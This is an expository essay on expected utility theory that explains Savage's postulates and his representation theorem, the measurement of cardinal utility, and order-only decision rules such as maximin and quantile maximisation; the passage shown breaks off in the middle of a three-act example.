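# Expected utility and guaranteed payoffs: Savage's axioms, and when a payoff fails to measure utility

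## How does a payoff differ from a utility, and what is a guaranteed payoff?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when it cannot be sure what they will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible consequence a number, weights each number by the probability of that consequence, adds up the results for each act, and picks the act with the largest sum. A more cautious rule is to ignore probabilities and pick the act whose worst possible result is best. The two rules often lead to different choices, and when they do, it matters what the numbers in the decision table stand for, because the first rule only makes sense for numbers of a particular kind.

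The best-known argument for the first rule comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. He proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility. Much of the vocabulary is also his. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma credits him with the now standard practice of setting out a decision as a table, with acts in the rows and states of the world in the columns.

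### States, acts and consequences

A state is a way the world may be, described in enough detail to settle everything relevant to the decision. A consequence is what happens to the agent. Savage meant this broadly, so a consequence can include money, health, the approval of friends and the well-being of other people. An act assigns a consequence to every state.

Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. The cook must either use the sixth egg or waste it, without knowing whether it is rotten.

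| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

The scheme can also handle uncertainty about what an act would lead to, as well as later decisions. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette can add that doubt to the states, which makes four of them instead of two. Later decisions can be built into the acts, so "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that fails" is a single act. Savage admitted that nobody could plan a whole life, or even a picnic, in one decision this way. Real tables therefore leave things out and describe what he called small worlds.

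Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which the description of a consequence is incomplete if some further circumstance would make the agent like that consequence more or less. Most tables fail this test, and Thoma says that her own opening example, about whether to spend a year living on a boat, fails it too. Her table mentions storm damage but not whether she would have enough money for the year.

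Savage's table describes consequences in words, but the expected-utility rule needs numbers. A payoff is the number written in a decision table for a consequence, whatever it measures. For the omelette, an obvious payoff is the number of eggs the cook gets to eat: 6 or 0 for the bowl, 6 or 5 for the saucer, and 5 either way for throwing the egg away. On these payoffs, the saucer is at least as good as both other acts in both states, so the choice seems settled. But the egg count leaves out having to wash the saucer, which is the only reason not to use it. A cook who hates washing up and is nearly certain that the egg is good has a sensible reason to use the bowl.

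### What makes a number a utility

A utility is also a number for each consequence, but it has to meet a condition that a payoff need not meet. The agent's preferences among acts must follow the expectation of these numbers. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(A, S₁) + p(S₂)·u(A, S₂) + …

where p(S₁) is the probability of the first state and u(A, S₁) is the utility of what A brings about in that state. In Thoma's boat example the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, life aboard has a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, and staying at home has a utility of 100 in both states. Life aboard then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should sail.

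A set of numbers can rank consequences correctly and still be unsuitable for calculating expected utility. An ordinal scale represents only order, so any change that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, on which talc is 1 and topaz is 8 because topaz scratches talc but not the reverse. These numbers don't mean that topaz is eight times as hard as talc, and 10 and 4,000 would work equally well if the minerals in between stayed in order.

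A cardinal scale also lets us compare differences, so we can meaningfully say that one gap is three times as large as another. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit is a familiar example. Utility has to be cardinal because a weighted sum of utilities depends on the sizes of the gaps between them.

The usual way to measure the gap in utility between two consequences goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with holidays. Suppose that someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and must choose between Bangkok for sure and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam. Such a choice is called a standard gamble. The chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the person finds the two options equally attractive.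 If that happens at a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

The method assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. The encyclopedia concedes that some readers will find this step too quick, and theorems like Savage's are meant to support it.

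### Four goals for certain, or a coin toss for ten

For example, an agent with ten goals might have to choose between two acts. The first achieves exactly four goals for certain. The second achieves all ten if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The payoff in the table is n, the number of goals achieved. Its expected value is 4 for the first act and 5 for the second.

Whether the agent should toss the coin depends on how its utility relates to the count. Here are three possible utilities, all of them zero when the agent achieves nothing.

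| Utility | No goals | Four goals | Ten goals | Expected utility, sure four | Expected utility, coin toss | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 | Coin toss |
| Square root of n | 0 | 2 | 3.16 | 2 | 1.58 | Sure four |
| n squared | 0 | 16 | 100 | 16 | 50 | Coin toss |

All three scales rank ten goals above four and four above none, so they are interchangeable as ordinal scales. But as utilities they represent agents with different preferences, one of whom should refuse the gamble that the other two should accept.

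The difference is easy to see if each utility scale is stretched or shrunk so that no goals count as 0 and ten goals count as 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of one half on every scale, so the choice depends on whether the utility of four goals is above or below one half. It is 0.4 when utility equals the count, about 0.63 with the square root and 0.16 with the square. These are also the chances of ten goals at which each agent would be indifferent in a standard gamble. The order of the outcomes shows only that the utility of four goals is between 0 and 1, which doesn't settle the choice.

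The four-or-ten choice is my-dear-simple arithmetic, but the same reversal turns up in everyday cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The utilities are 10 for a dry walk with free hands, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

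The square root is a concave utility, one that rises with a quantity but by less and less. The first four goals add 2 to the agent's utility, and the remaining six add only about 1.16. An agent with concave utility is risk averse in the quantity, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount. The strength of this preference depends on the curve. The square-root agent would accept 2.5 certain goals in place of the coin toss, although the toss has an expected value of 5 goals. The agent whose utility is the square of the count prefers the toss even to seven certain goals.

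For economists, the most familiar example is money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing may be worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man, while a pauper who owns the ticket could reasonably sell it at that price. Each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. In a similar example from Thoma, someone with $100, whose utility is the square root of wealth, can take an even bet to lose the $100 or gain $125. The bet has an expected gain of $12.50, but it lowers expected utility from 10 to 7.5, so this person should decline. Bernoulli also saw exceptions, such as a rich prisoner a little short of his ransom, who may care more about the last ducats than about all the earlier ones.

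Someone who takes the guaranteed four goals because their utility is concave is following the expected-utility rule exactly. The choice looks cautious only if the options are measured in goals instead of utility.

### Two senses of "guaranteed"

People use "guaranteed" in two senses, and the egg count illustrates both. If the cook throws the sixth egg away, the omelette has five eggs whatever the state of the egg. This is a sure payoff, meaning that the act gives the same payoff in every state. If the cook uses the saucer, the omelette has five eggs or six. The payoff varies but cannot fall below five, and this minimum is the act's worst-case guarantee. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* calls this minimum the "security level".

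The worst case of a sure payoff is the payoff itself, so the sure four goals guarantee four, while the coin toss guarantees zero. But an act can have a high worst-case payoff without having a sure one. Suppose a third act achieved five goals on heads and nine on tails. An agent that wanted to know in advance how many goals it would achieve would still have to take the sure four, but an agent that wanted protection against a bad result would take the third act, which achieves more than four goals however the coin lands. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the sure four here unless they valued knowing in advance for its own sake, in which case the count of goals leaves out part of the consequence.

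A payoff can also be the same in every state while the consequence varies. Throwing the egg away gives a five-egg omelette whether the egg is good or rotten, but if it is good, the cook has wasted it. Likewise, four goals "for certain" might be four important goals in one state and four trivial ones in another.

Maximin chooses the act with the best worst-case guarantee. In the original choice it picks the sure four on all three scales, because the sure act's minimum is 4 on the first, 2 on the second and 16 on the third, while the gamble's minimum is 0 on each. Maximin uses only the order of the payoffs, so no order-preserving change of the numbers can alter its choice. Loading the coin heavily in favour of heads would not alter it either, which critics count among the rule's defects.

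### Where the disagreement lies

People who disagree about whether to take the sure four may be disagreeing about how to measure utility. Anyone who says that the coin toss is better because five is more than four assumes that utility rises linearly with the number of goals, or at least that the utility of four goals is less than halfway between the utilities of none and ten. That may be true of a given agent, but it needs a separate defence, which the instruction to maximise expected utility does not provide.

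People can also disagree about whether a guarantee may outweigh expected utility when utility is measured properly. The meaning of that question depends on what a utility is, and Thoma sets out two views. Constructivists hold that utilities are only a convenient way to represent preferences. On this view, the choice between a guaranteed four goals and the coin toss cannot by itself set a guarantee against expected utility, because that choice is a standard gamble and so part of the evidence for the utility of four goals. An agent that takes the four goals shows only that, for it, their utility is at least halfway between the utilities of the coin toss's two outcomes. A conflict can appear only across several choices that no single set of utilities fits.

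Realists think that utility is a real psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire, so for them the conflict can arise immediately. An agent might want each of its ten goals equally strongly, so that its utility is the number it achieves, and still take the sure four because it cares that the result is certain. This certainty is a property of the whole act across all the states, not of any one consequence, so the expected-utility formula leaves it out. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work Thoma discusses, argues that caring about such features can be rational, although Savage's postulates rule it out.

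## What did Savage prove about expected utility?

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) derived a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence from an agent's preferences among acts alone. His postulates rule out caring about certainty for its own sake. By the early 1950s, Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from betting behaviour by treating the value of money as fixed, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities by treating the probabilities as known. Savage formalised a way to derive both at once, which Ramsey had sketched but never fully formalised, as Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) note in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*.

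Write f ≽ g when the agent likes act f at least as much as act g, f ≻ g when it strictly prefers f, and f ∼ g when it is indifferent. If the agent's preferences satisfy the seven postulates below, then there are a probability P and a utility u such that

f ≽ g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g),

where P and u supply the numbers for the expected utilities. Only one P will do, and u is fixed except for its zero and unit.

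The agent needs preferences among far more acts than it will ever have the chance to choose, because any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act. Schmeidler and Wakker describe a problem with three available acts, four consequences and eight states. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign four consequences to eight states, so the agent must also rank 65,533 unavailable acts. Some of these are constant acts, such as "ten goals in every state". In Savage's theory, preferring one consequence to another means preferring the corresponding constant act.

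### The businessman and the first three postulates

P1. For any acts, f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

Savage assumed that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences do not run in a circle. A man who prefers a swim to a shower, and a shower to a beer, must prefer the swim to the beer. Savage admitted that he could not refute someone who insisted on circular preferences. But when he noticed such preferences in himself, he felt as uncomfortable as he did about contradictory beliefs, and he soon changed one of the three. He was more tentative about whether an agent must be able to compare every pair of acts. People do feel undecided, but he guessed that a theory allowing for this would lose much power and gain little realism.

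Savage drew his next two postulates from an example. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a piece of property, and he considers the coming presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he should buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. He did not adopt it as a postulate, because it depends on what the businessman would do if he knew who would win, and the theory has no term for knowledge. He looked instead for postulates about preferences that would serve the same purpose.

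Let fEh be the act that gives the consequences of f if event E happens and those of h if it does not.

P2. fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

If two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur, the choice between them does not depend on those shared outcomes. Pawitan and Lee illustrate this in *On rereading Savage* (2021) with four bets on a three-horse race.

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
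|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Here E is the event that A or B wins. If C wins, f and g both pay nothing, while f′ and g′ both pay $100. So an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. P2 is the most disputed of the postulates, and the counterexamples of Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg are both sets of choices that violate it.

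Savage could define preferring f to g *given* E as preferring fEh to gEh, because P2 ensures that the choice of h makes no difference.

P3. If E is not null, then xEh ≽ yEh if and only if x ≽ y.

Here x and y are consequences, and a null event is one that the agent treats as practically impossible, so it doesn't care what an act would give if that event happened. P3 means that learning that some event has happened does not change the ranking of consequences. Savage raised an apparent counterexample himself. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replied that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, whose consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim.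 Learning that there will be no water does not change how the person ranks those consequences. The reply works, but it makes P3 depend on how the consequences are described. An agent whose "four goals" matter more in one state than in another can violate P3 without being unreasonable.

Pawitan and Lee object that the businessman is a poor illustration of P2, because he compares two acts and P2 concerns four. They think the story instead illustrates dominance, the principle that an act which does at least as well in every case is at least as good overall. But the missing acts are easy to supply, and one of them is "buy only if the Republican wins". If he prefers buying given a Republican victory, he prefers this mixed act to not buying at all, since the two differ only if the Republican wins. If he prefers buying given a Democratic victory, he prefers buying outright to the mixed act, since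 those two differ only if the Democrat wins. By P1, he prefers buying to not buying. No seller would offer the mixed act, but that doesn't matter, because the agent has preferences among all conceivable acts.

In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove that, assuming P1, P2 is equivalent to a dominance condition: if the states are divided into finitely many events and f is at least as good as g given each event, then f is at least as good as g overall. P3 is equivalent to a similar condition on the consequences themselves: if f gives at least as good a consequence as g in each event, then f is at least as good as g, and it is strictly better if its consequence is better in some event that is not null.

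The two postulates are logically independent. An agent whose ranking of consequences changes with the state can satisfy P2 and violate P3, and some agents who do not maximise expected utility satisfy P3 and violate P2. Baccelli and Hartmann therefore propose a combined condition as a formal version of the sure-thing principle. They show its use by adding an Independent candidate to the story. The businessman might be able to compare the consequences directly for some winners but have only a conditional preference for the others. The combined condition would let him put these comparisons together, which neither P2 nor P3 would do alone.

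They also found that P3 is stronger than Savage's proof requires. Given the other postulates, he could have replaced it with a slightly strengthened form of "obvious dominance", which applies only when the worst consequence of one act is at least as good as the best consequence of the other. Very few people would reject that, so nearly all the controversial content of the sure-thing principle is in P2.

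### The other four postulates

P4. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

Savage imagines someone who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, he presumably thinks it more likely to be good. P4 requires that he would also pick it if the prize were a penny. The prize may affect how much he cares about winning, but not which event he bets on.

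P5. There are consequences x and y with x ≻ y.

An agent violates P5 if it is indifferent between all consequences, including between achieving ten goals and achieving none. An observer could learn nothing about such an agent's beliefs from its choices.

P6. If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x the states can be divided into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i.

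Suppose an agent prefers ten goals for certain to four. The next thirty tosses of a coin divide the states into 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences. P6 requires that, for some number of tosses, the agent would still prefer the ten goals even if one of the possible sequences would leave it with none. The agent doesn't have to think the coin is fair.

P6 also excludes consequences that are infinitely good or bad. If death were infinitely bad, no gain could justify even the smallest risk of it. Savage thought that nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend really has such preferences.

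P7. If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with ≼ in place of ≽.

Here g(s) is the consequence of g in state s, treated as a constant act. If an agent would rather have four goals for certain than any of the prizes in a lottery, it should not prefer the lottery to the four goals. This follows from the other postulates when the lottery has finitely many prizes, but not when it has infinitely many.

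Savage proved this with an example. The payoffs are numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The agent values an act at its expected payoff plus a bonus, which is the probability of a payoff arbitrarily close to 1. No act with finitely many payoffs earns the bonus, so among those acts the agent simply maximises expected utility. The states are the positive integers. Each single integer has probability zero, but the even integers together have probability one half. (This is possible because Savage's probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events.) Let f pay 0 at odd numbers and 1 − 1/n at each even number n. Its expected payoff is 1/2 and its bonus is 1/2, so it is worth 1. Let g be the same except that it pays 1/2 at odd numbers. Then g is worth 3/4 + 1/2 = 1.25, so the agent prefers it to f. Yet every payoff that g can give is less than 1, so the agent prefers f to getting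 any one of those payoffs for certain.

P1 to P4 are requirements of consistency. Savage meant them chiefly as a way to check his own decisions, much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs, and only secondarily as a rough prediction of how people behave. To assess the remaining postulates, Schmeidler and Wakker ask which ones an agent automatically satisfies if it maximises expected utility. Such an agent satisfies P1 to P4 and also P7, which is a technical condition, but it need not satisfy P5 or P6. P5 only excludes a trivial case. P6 is a substantial assumption about how finely the agent can divide the world, and it requires infinitely many states. An agent whose decision involves only the six faces of a die could therefore maximise expected utility and still violate P6.

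### From bets to probabilities

The proof begins with bets. Event A counts as at least as likely as event B if the agent likes betting on A at least as much as betting on B for the same prize. By P4, the choice of prize does not affect this comparison, so the bets put all events in a single order.

The order behaves as one would expect of probabilities. No event is less likely than the impossible event. If neither A nor B overlaps with a third event D, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D". This second condition is P2 applied to bets. Savage explained it by treating the payout on D as a consolation prize. Someone choosing between bets on A and B should not change his mind just because both bets will also pay out if D happens.

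But an order is not yet a set of numbers. An order of events can satisfy these conditions and still match no probability at all, even with finitely many states, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959. Savage used P6 to close the gap. Suppose for simplicity that the agent considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. It would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any 300 of them, but would rather bet on any 301 of them than on rain. Its probability of rain must then lie between 300/1,024 and 301/1,024, or roughly 0.293 and 0.294. With twenty tosses the range shrinks to about a millionth. In general, if k(B, n) is the largest number of cells, out of n, that are together no more likely than B, then

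P(B) = the limit of k(B, n)/n as n grows.

Any other probability that agreed with the agent's bets would have to fall within the same shrinking range, so there is only one.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. De Finetti had assumed that an agent can divide the world into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought it easier to accept that an agent can divide it into small events, and showed that P6 then yields divisions as even as the argument needs.

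### From probabilities to utilities

Savage next proved that the value of an act with finitely many consequences depends only on the probabilities of those consequences. If the agent thinks heads and tails equally likely, an act that gives ten goals on heads and none on tails is as good as one that gives ten on tails and none on heads. He proved the general result by swapping consequences between equally likely events, one pair at a time, and showing that no swap changes the value of the act. This let him treat each act as a lottery, a list of consequences with their probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done from the start.

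The rest of the proof relies mostly on two facts about lotteries. First, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers a 30% chance of the first to a 30% chance of the second when the other 70% is the same in both cases. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which Savage derived from his own postulates, mainly P2. Second, if the agent ranks a consequence between a better one and a worse one, there is exactly one probability p at which it is indifferent between getting that consequence for certain and a lottery that gives the better one with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Without such a p, the agent's preference would jump at some point as the chance of the better consequence rose, and P6 rules out jumps.

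That probability becomes the utility. Suppose that ten goals is the best consequence and none the worst, and that the agent is indifferent between four certain goals and a 0.4 chance of all ten. Consider an act that gives ten goals with probability 1/4, four with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4. Independence lets us replace the four goals with the lottery that the agent finds equally good. The only possible results are now ten goals and none, and the chance of ten is

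1/4 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.45.

This is also the expected utility of the original act, with utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. Any act with finitely many consequences can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of the best result, and the agent prefers the act with the higher chance. The theorem involves an expectation and not some other kind of average because each utility is itself a probability of getting the best result. We therefore combine the utilities by the ordinary rules for compound chances, multiplying each by the probability of its consequence and adding the products.

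If a utility function u represents a person's preferences through expected utility, then so does u′ = au + b for any positive a and any b, and Savage proved that no other function does. Finally, he used P7 to extend the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, argue that Savage's proof didn't need to go through lotteries. To use von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, Savage needed an event for every probability between 0 and 1, which is why P6 has to be so strong. Abdellaoui and Wakker's proof is simpler and builds expected utility directly from comparisons of events. They keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out any infinite sequence of non-overlapping, equally likely events that are not null. The second, which they call solvability, is that if improving an act throughout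 an event B would change it from worse than another act g to better than g, then there is a part of B on which the same improvement makes the act exactly as good as g.

These conditions allow some cases that Savage's proof excludes. For example, suppose an agent bets on a fair die for a single prize. It prefers a bet on two faces to a bet on one, but adding any other face to the one-face bet makes the two equally good, so no division of the six states is fine enough for P6. Abdellaoui and Wakker's conditions still hold. Their theorem covers only acts with finitely many consequences, so they do not need P7, and for those acts Savage's result follows from theirs. They relax Savage's requirement that states be finely divisible, but their proof still does not apply to an agent that rejects P2.

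### Measuring the utility of four goals

The probability p in the proof is the answer to a standard gamble. With u(worst) = 0 and u(best) = 1, indifference between a middling consequence m and the gamble means that

u(m) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Suppose an agent can choose between four goals for certain and a gamble that yields either ten goals or none. It takes the sure four when the chance of ten is 0.5, as in the original coin toss, takes the gamble when the chance is 0.8, and is indifferent when the chance is 0.7. Then u(4) = 0.7, and the agent was right, given its own preferences, to refuse the coin toss.

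So far we have only redescribed the agent's choices. The theory starts to make predictions when we measure the utility of a second consequence. Suppose the same procedure gives u(7) = 0.9. We can now predict a choice we have not yet observed, between four certain goals and a chance of seven. A 75% chance of seven has an expected utility of 0.675, so the agent should keep the sure four. An 80% chance has 0.72, so it should gamble. If it gambles at 75% or refuses at 80%, either no utilities fit all its choices and it has violated at least one postulate, or we have measured badly.

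An agent's preferences are easy to mismeasure, because giving the agent what it chooses changes its later choices. In Savage's example, a hot man can have a swim, a shower or a beer. Once he has had his swim, his choices no longer show whether he would have preferred the shower or the beer. Savage reports a solution from the statistician W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, we draw two at random, and he gets the one he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank all three honestly, and we have to deliver only one.

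### What does not follow from the theorem

Savage's theorem derives the utility function from the agent's preferences rather than assuming it. The three agents who valued n goals at n, the square root of n and n squared can all satisfy every postulate, so the theorem does not require an agent to maximise the expected number of goals.

Savage was explicit about this for money. Early writers on probability had advised gamblers to maximise expected winnings, and he thought the advice sound mainly when the stakes are small. If u changes smoothly with wealth, then near the agent's present wealth w₀ it is almost a straight line:

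u(w) ≈ u(w₀) + (w − w₀) × u′(w₀).

Dollars can therefore approximate utility over a small enough range. But a choice between achieving all of the goals and achieving none of them covers the whole range, so the approximation is no use there.

Savage's postulates also imply that utilities must be bounded, which he overlooked at first. He did think a bound was reasonable. If utility were the logarithm of wealth, a millionaire would be indifferent between keeping the million and tossing a coin for either $10,000 or $100 million, which struck Savage as preposterous. But he declined to assume a bound in 1954, because unbounded utilities are often mathematically convenient. In a footnote to the 1972 edition, he reported that he and Peter Fishburn had since discovered, to his surprise, that the postulates already imply one, and he cited Fishburn's 1970 book.

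To see why, suppose that utility had no upper limit. An act f could then give prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds at least 1 to the expected utility of f, so the agent prefers f to any single consequence. Now let g be the same act with its smallest prize replaced by something worse. The agent still prefers g to any single consequence. Since f is better than everything that g can give, P7 implies that f is at least as good as g. By the same reasoning, g is at least as good as f, so the agent must be indifferent between them. But g is worse than f with probability 1/2 and otherwise the same, so by P2 and P3 the agent must prefer f. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. A similar argument shows that it has a lower limit.

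This causes no trouble if there are at most ten goals, since the count cannot exceed ten. But if there is no limit to how many goals an agent might achieve, the number achieved cannot be its utility in Savage's sense.

Finally, Savage proved only that the agent chooses as if it maximises expected utility, and other descriptions can fit the same preferences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences fitting a probability also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For instance, we could describe an agent as believing in heads and in tails to degree 0.25 each, if we add that it weights each utility by the square root of the degree of belief. Both square roots are 0.5, so the agent chooses exactly like someone who gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Savage's P is unique only if we have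 already decided that the agent weights utilities by its degrees of belief and adds up the results.

The same trick works for utility. Suppose that an agent ranks acts by taking the expected square root of the number of goals and then squaring the result. It values the sure four at 4 and the coin toss at 2.5, and it always chooses like the agent whose utility is the square root. We could not determine from any of its choices whether its utility is concave or whether it wants each goal equally and combines the possibilities cautiously.

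Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Edward Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or just different notations for the same one. Constructivists about utility can ignore the question, but realists have to address it. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that these theorems don't show that the probability built from an agent's preferences must match its degrees of belief. He proposes starting from probabilities and utilities instead, and using dominance to justify a version of the expected-utility rule.

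People have used theorems like Savage's to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and also to argue that a rational agent must have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, draw the most sweeping conclusion, that the theorems can't support either use. On the second, a defender of Savage can reply that anyone who accepts the postulates as requirements of reason has to accept that rational preferences follow *some* expected utility. That reply seems right, but only about preferences.

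## What can be decided when payoffs only give an order?

Savage's agent can compare any two gambles, and its utilities are derived from those comparisons. We often know much less. A student may know only that she would rather be a doctor than a teacher and a teacher than a clerk. This ranking is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes. She needs more information to choose between gambles, or a rule that uses only the ranking.

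### Why averaging ranks fails

Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes as worst, middle and best. It must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two. Any three increasing numbers record the ranking equally well.

| Worst | Middle | Best | Average for the coin toss | Sure middle outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Ties |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Loses |
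| 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 | Wins |

If we know only the ranking, we have no reason to prefer one row of numbers to another, so the decision depends on which row we choose arbitrarily.

Some comparisons do come out the same on every coding. If the three outcomes have the numbers a < b < c, the average for an act is

a + (b − a) × P(middle or better) + (c − b) × P(best).

Because the two gaps can be any positive numbers, one act has at least as high an average as another on every coding exactly when its chances of the best outcome and of the middle outcome or better are both at least as high. This relation is called stochastic dominance, and it extends to any number of outcomes. Neither act dominates the other here, because the coin toss has the higher chance of the best outcome (1/2 against 0) and the sure act has the higher chance of the middle outcome or better (1 against 1/2).

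### Pareto's argument and Savage's answer

Economists once used utility to measure a person's well-being, without reference to probability. It seemed to explain, for instance, why a poor man walks in the rain when a rich man would take a cab, since paying the fare would reduce the poor man's utility more. Vilfredo Pareto objected that if one function ranks guaranteed outcomes correctly, so does every increasing function of it. All of these functions predict the same choices among guaranteed outcomes, so these choices can't show that one difference in utility is larger than another.

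Savage agreed. He thought it enough to say that rich men spend freely to avoid discomfort, while poor men put up with discomfort to save money. But some critics went further and used Pareto's argument against von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage thought that they had been misled by a word. In the older sense, a utility is any function that ranks things correctly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility must also satisfy

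V(αf + βg) = αV(f) + βV(g),

where αf + βg is a lottery that gives gamble f with probability α and gamble g with probability β = 1 − α.

The earlier agent has utilities of 0 for no goals, 0.7 for four and 1 for ten, so it values the coin toss between none and ten at 0.5. If we square the value of every gamble, the sure four is worth 0.49 and the toss 0.25, which preserves the ranking. But 0.25 is not the average of 0 and 1, so the squared values violate the equation. If we instead square the values of the outcomes and then take averages, the sure four is worth 0.49 and the toss 0.5, so we wrongly predict that the agent prefers the toss.

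Pareto was therefore right that choices among guaranteed outcomes reveal only an order, but choices among gambles reveal more. Whether a payoff is "only ordinal" often depends on which choices we have observed rather than on the kind of outcome.

### Rules that use only the order

Maximax, which picks the act with the best possible outcome, gives the same answer on every coding, as maximin does. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek 2010) derives, from axioms in Savage's framework, a family of rules with maximin and maximax at its two ends. The agent compares acts by a fixed quantile of their outcomes. With a hundred equally likely states, an agent that uses the 0.1 quantile lists each act's outcomes from worst to best and looks at the tenth, while an agent that uses the median looks at the fiftieth. Recoding the outcomes never changes which one is in a given position on the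 list.

Rostek recommends the approach for outcomes such as careers, letter grades and online ratings, which can be ranked but have no obvious distances between them. It could also suit an adviser who must choose for people with different tastes and will assume only that they prefer more to less. Some familiar rules require more than an order. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of an act's best and worst payoffs, and minimax regret subtracts one payoff from another.

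A quantile ignores most of what an act might lead to. Suppose two acts each give the middle outcome with a 51% chance, but otherwise the first gives the worst outcome and the second gives the best. Both have the middle outcome as their median, so an agent that maximises the median is indifferent between them, even though the second is clearly better. This problem is hard to avoid, because Rostek cites a proof by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only ordinal criteria that never reverse stochastic dominance. Rostek also warns against using quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters.

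Stochastic dominance itself avoids this mistake, but it leaves many pairs of acts unranked. It can't rank two acts when one has the better worst case and the other has the better best case, as in most choices between a guarantee and a gamble.

Being unable to rank two acts is different from being indifferent between them. Lehmann, in *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, gives the example of betting on heads with one of three coins. The first is fair. We know nothing about the other two except that the second lands heads more often than the third. Someone might be unable to rank the first coin against either of the others, yet prefer the second to the third. Indifference would not allow this, because two acts that are each as good as a third must be equally good. Savage had doubts about theories with unranked pairs, but Lehmann built one and could derive the sure-thing principle from its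 postulates.

### Preferring the act that more probably does better

Another rule is to prefer the act that is more likely to give the better outcome. It seems to rank every pair of acts without using the distances between payoffs. In an example with three equally likely states, 3 stands for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 1 | 2 |
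| g | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 2 | 3 |

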